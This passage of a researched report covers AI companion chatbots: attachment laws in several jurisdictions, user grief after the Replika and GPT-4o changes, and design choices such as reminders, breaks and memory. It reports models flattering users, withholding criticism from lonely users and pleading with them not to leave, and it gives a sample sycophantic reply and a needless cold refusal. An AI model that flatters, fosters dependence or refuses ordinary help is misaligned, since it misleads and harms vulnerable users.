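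New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction and every three hours. It protects both adults and children, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the first chatbot law to add protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it may cover a general-purpose chatbot even if the company never advertised it as a friend.

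SB 243 requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. The company must also send break reminders every three hours to users it knows are minors, and protect them from sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

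In September 2026 California passed Adam's Law, a stricter law for children named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law will replace SB 243's specific duties to known minors, and its main requirements start on July 1, 2027 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). Companies will have to assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, reduce the risks they find, and submit to independent audits. The law measures severe psychological harm by what would be foreseeable for "a reasonable child", so this standard does not depend on how attached a particular child is.

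Other provisions address the bond itself. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Companies must also try to prevent excessive flattery and requests for purchases supposedly needed to maintain the relationship. A prosecutor can act without proving that a violation caused harm, but a child who sues must have suffered actual harm. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* adds that families can sue only over certain violations, including failing to make crisis referrals or prevent harmful replies.

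If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law requires the company either to notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or to give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Lecher describes the alert to parents as mandatory, but companies can choose the crisis line instead. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help a family in court, but they also preserve some of the child's most private writing. The law also gives companies a reason to exclude children, since doing so avoids most of its duties.

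Connecticut passed its law, SB 5, in May 2026. Companies must respond to expressions of self-harm, disclose that the companion is an AI if users could mistake it for a person, and avoid "anthropomorphic deception", according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* reports that companies may not offer minors companions capable of sexually explicit interactions. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation as Seen Through Connecticut's Omnibus AI* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law and that most of its duties for businesses start in 2027. Sidley expects the companion rules to affect many general-purpose chatbots too.

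The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation where significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on that list, so a lonely but otherwise healthy adult would probably have to rely on the general ban on manipulation. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious.

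China's internet regulator proposed a broader approach in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft covers AI that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. Companies could not make it a design goal to replace social contact or create dependence, and they could not obstruct a user who wants to leave. They would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user clearly threatened suicide. These requirements come close to a duty of care to attached adults, but they would involve a great deal of monitoring. Regulators often revise such drafts, so the adopted rules may differ.

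| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | Who can sue or enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | All users | Crisis procedure, regular AI reminders | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Crisis procedure, AI disclosure, break reminders for minors | People injured by a violation |
| California Adam's Law (mainly from July 2027) | Under-18s | Risk assessments, audits, limits on use and on relationship claims | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
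| Connecticut SB 5 (mostly from 2027) | All users, with extra duties to minors | Crisis procedure, AI disclosure, no sexual companions for minors | Attorney general |
| EU AI Act | People in the EU | No seriously harmful manipulation, AI disclosure | Regulators |
| China's draft rules (December 2025) | All users, with extra duties to minors | Checks for dependence, easy exit, human help in a crisis | Regulators |

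American statutes mostly require that adults be told the companion is an AI and be referred to crisis services if they seem suicidal. Neither requirement would do much for someone who knows it's an AI, isn't suicidal, and stays up every night because it pleads with them not to leave. That person could try a negligence or consumer protection claim, but would need to show an injury courts recognize, and lost sleep may not be enough. Adam's Law will require companies to try to prevent some of this behavior toward children. Users will lose those protections when they turn 18, unless the company has chosen to apply them to everyone instead of checking ages.

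## What should a product do when its users are attached?

A warm chatbot helps people say things they find hard to say, but warmth can also encourage dependence and lead some models to make more mistakes. Making the chatbot colder is risky once people rely on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that users often expressed dependence after confiding a problem and receiving support, and that they were hurt when a reply fell short. One user protested, "and you're asking for my name," just after disclosing a wife's affair.

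The best evidence of how sudden coldness from a chatbot affects users comes from Replika in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, when the companies changed chatbots that many people had grown close to.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind the app, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning. About half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had flirted with paying subscribers now replied, "let's change the subject". Users described rejection and heartbreak on Reddit, and moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

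De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the app update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Posts containing mental health terms rose from 0.13% of the total to 0.65%. The counts came from software that made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labeled sad, 65 expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion. Some users were also angry as customers, and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

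One experiment helps to separate the effect of the coldness from that of the lost feature. Researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version nothing changed, and in the other the companion lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could restore the old companion. The table shows how much participants expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

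| Imagined update | No way back | Can restore the old companion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to restore the companion made its coldness less painful, but people still expected to mourn far more than if it hadn't changed. When the companion hadn't changed, the offer made things slightly worse, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

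Improvements could hurt too. In a further experiment, expected mourning was 14 with no change, 21 when the companion got better at understanding language, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands of other people and love hundreds of them. All of these participants were predicting how they would react to changes described in a few sentences, so the size of the effects is uncertain, but the results suggest that a company can't judge an update by its technical quality alone.

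### OpenAI retires GPT-4o, twice

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes the new model as reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Posts that described the change as forced were much more likely to demand rights than posts that said little or nothing about lost choice (52% compared with 15%), but no more likely to express grief. The 52% figure is rough because it comes from only 31 posts. These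 results suggest that giving users a choice might calm the protest without removing the grief.

OpenAI gave notice the second time it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, announcing on January 29, 2026, that the model would leave on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had better personalities, that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because free users couldn't choose the model, and it still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

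Giving users two weeks' notice did not prevent a reaction. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. The campaign was well organized by then, so the peak doesn't show that the second removal hurt users more than the first.

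Some users tried to rebuild their companion through OpenAI's developer API, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. But Wu notes that the version closest to ChatGPT's disappeared from the API on February 17, leaving an older one. People who moved to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had adjusted in response to GPT-4o's admirers, lost that model too when it was retired on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

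A later study by De Freitas and colleagues, which Boles describes, used 54,861 Reddit posts to compare reactions to the Replika change and the first removal of GPT-4o. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. Among posts expressing loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also used words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The posters were self-selected, and nobody assessed them clinically. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but no proof of addiction or of attachment in the full psychological sense. People can still grieve without meeting either definition.

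### How to change a companion people rely on

Neither company was necessarily wrong to change its product. Replika had to satisfy a regulator, and OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Some of the traits users wanted to keep may have made the model unsafe. A company can't promise to run a faulty model forever, but it can control how it makes the change.

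Lai recommends archives, temporary access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. These measures are sensible but may not be enough. The final version of China's rules on humanlike AI, which took effect on July 15, 2026, bans companies from encouraging emotional dependence. At least two large platforms removed user-created companions. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a graduate student who saw the notice on July 3 and tried to save her companion. The platform let users take screenshots or import chosen chats into a separate app, but she could not transfer any chats because someone else had created her companion's character.

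Other users didn't try, because they believed a companion on another service would not be the same one, even with the same memories. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which studied the Chinese withdrawals, concludes that keeping the service and the data does not guarantee that users will feel the relationship has continued. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) adds that the loss is ambiguous, since the app may still open and reply. It favors endings that let people look back on the relationship and then turn to the rest of their lives, rather than memorials that might keep them ruminating.

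Companies should therefore give more than two weeks' notice, keep the old version available for a limited time, and let people save their conversations. When a danger is urgent, a company may have to act at once, but it can still explain why. Replika left its users unsure why the change had happened and how long it would last.

### Reminders that it's an AI

New York and California already require some reminders that a companion is not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may fail or backfire, as summarized in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human, so a reminder could encourage them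 to confide more and grow closer. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone. In one extreme case, a young person who died by suicide wrote a final message about joining the chatbot in its own reality.

This is an opinion paper, and a single message can't show how often reminders do harm. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a persuasion experiment with 1,500 people, supports the first point. Of those who saw no AI label, 98% knew they had talked to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did make it less persuasive. By analogy, a companion app might do more good by disclosing that it earns money when users stay than by repeating that it is software.

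Labeling a chatbot as an AI can still matter early on. In the German experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI, though these were strangers meeting for the first time. A reminder also makes sense when a user seems to think that a person is typing or that the chatbot is conscious. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that timing matters, and a reminder that appears every three hours could easily interrupt a confession.

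### Breaks

The nearest evidence on breaks comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly (a standardized effect of 0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to using AI. Those who took the longer break also saw more people in person. Some asked others for help with tasks they would normally have given to the AI.

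People had agreed to this two-week break, and 84% of them used AI mostly for productivity. The break was a much stronger measure than a pop-up suggesting a pause after three hours, but much milder than separating someone from their main source of comfort for two weeks. For an attached user, a better first step is probably to make leaving easy. The chatbot can suggest stopping when the conversation reaches a natural pause, and say a plain goodbye when the user wants to go.

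### Limits on claims of feeling

Some apps are designed to claim feelings. Chen and Hiniker mention one, Nika AI, whose companions write a journal entry about their feelings once a conversation passes fifty exchanges. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, users described comforting needy companions, which is a good reason to stop a chatbot from claiming that it suffers when someone leaves. The experiments are less decisive about whether such claims make people attached. The friendliest model that Kirk and colleagues tested differed from the others in more than its claims of feeling, so we can't isolate their effect.

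A chatbot can be warm without claiming to have feelings. It can say "That sounds like a lonely weekend," which is about the user's feelings, instead of "I was lonely without you," which is about its own supposed feelings. Dropping the second kind of sentence should do little harm with new users, since strangers tend to dislike a chatbot that claims a relationship with them. But dropping it overnight for someone who has heard "I love you" every night for a year would repeat Replika's mistake. Companies could start with new characters and explain the change to existing users before making it. Activation capping might help keep a model from promising lifelong devotion, but researchers have tried it only with simulated users.

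### Pointing people to other people

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users over time, found that those who disclosed more to chatbots spent less time with people in person. Less time in person was associated with lower well-being, but the indirect effect of disclosure on well-being was tiny (−0.02 on a standardized scale), and the study can't show that disclosure caused either. It gives some support to products encouraging human contact, but not to their treating every disclosure as a danger sign.

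The way a chatbot refers people to a crisis service seems to affect whether they use it. In a 2019 randomized trial on Koko, a peer-support app, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock tested a short intervention that asked people who seemed to be in crisis what might stop them from using a crisis service, then responded to those worries. People who received it were 23% more likely to report using a service than those who got the usual referral. A phone number alone can feel like a dismissal, particularly to someone who has just said something painful. Outside a crisis, a chatbot could help a user write to a friend instead of advising them to "reach out".

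### Leaving out the memory profile

A memory profile made some models much more likely to excuse a user's conduct, so a product could leave the profile out when a question calls for correction. This would work well for a question about whether the Earth is flat, but badly for one about fasting from someone whose profile mentions an eating disorder.

In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), deciding when and how a companion should use its memory is a design problem in itself. In one possible design, the model drafts its judgment without the profile, then reads the profile and revises that judgment only if the profile contains a relevant fact. Loneliness might change the tone, but only something like a history of threats would change the advice. Someone would need to test whether models can adjust the tone without changing the advice, since reading the profile could bring the sycophancy back.

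### What companies say they do

OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. That September, it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a specific model. The replacement may be safer, but the switch could feel to the user like a friend's personality suddenly changing when they need support.

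In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI based the estimates on its own definitions, which it applied to conversations, and said that such rare cases were hard to detect. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who graded replies found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, which means more than half of the bad replies remained. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

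Anthropic's guidance for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude give emotional support to people who rely on it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In a later analysis of about 1.5 million conversations, an automated classifier found severe signs of attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, in roughly one in 1,200.

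These figures don't establish that one company's users are more attached than the other's, because OpenAI counted users and messages, Anthropic counted conversations, and each chose its own threshold. An attached person also has many conversations, and only some of them show the attachment.

Character.AI has announced measures but no rates. In late 2024 it introduced a notice after an hour-long session and a disclaimer in every chat that the character isn't a real person. It later closed open-ended chat to minors. Its adult users are more likely than ChatGPT's to have come for a relationship, so its rate would be more informative than either of the other two rates.

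### Three replies to one question

Suppose a lonely woman has confided in a chatbot for several weeks. She has mentioned that her sister sat with her in the hospital in March. Tonight she writes that her sister called her "exhausting" in front of the family, and she asks whether to cut her off.

A sycophantic reply might be: "You've given her so many chances, and she keeps showing you that you don't matter. Cutting her off is self-respect. And you're not alone. You have me."

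A cold one might be: "I'm an AI and can't advise on family relationships. A licensed therapist may be able to help."

A caring but candid reply might be: "That sounds humiliating, and I can see why you don't want to talk to her. But I don't think one remark is enough reason to cut her off. I've only heard your side, and you told me she stayed with you in the hospital. If she has threatened or hurt you, that would change my answer. Otherwise, you could wait a few days and tell her how it felt. Would you like help working out what to say?"

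She might enjoy the first reply most. But a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, quoted in Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, found that chatbots affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. People trusted the sycophantic advice, but it made them less willing to make peace. Her loneliness adds to the risk, because models in experiments by Li and colleagues withheld more criticism when users mentioned being lonely. Telling her "You have me" also encourages her to replace her sister with the product.

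The cold reply avoids bad advice, but it leaves her without support just after she has disclosed something painful. The Replika findings suggest that attached users may experience that as rejection. Tappin points out that a chatbot's harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If she would have called a friend, she loses little from a refusal, but if she would have sent her sister an angry message, the refusal does nothing to stop her.

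The third reply is kind about her feelings but doesn't treat them as proof of who was right. It mentions the sister's side, which the sycophantic replies in Cheng's study did less often. The model could openly defend its use of the profile, because the hospital visit is evidence about the sister that it would not have had otherwise. The reply also allows that cutting the sister off may be right, which a chatbot that always urged reconciliation would not do.

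Researchers have not tested these three replies on attached users over several months. She might resent the candid reply tonight and rate it below the first, so a company that trains on immediate ratings could teach its model to tell her to cut off her sister.
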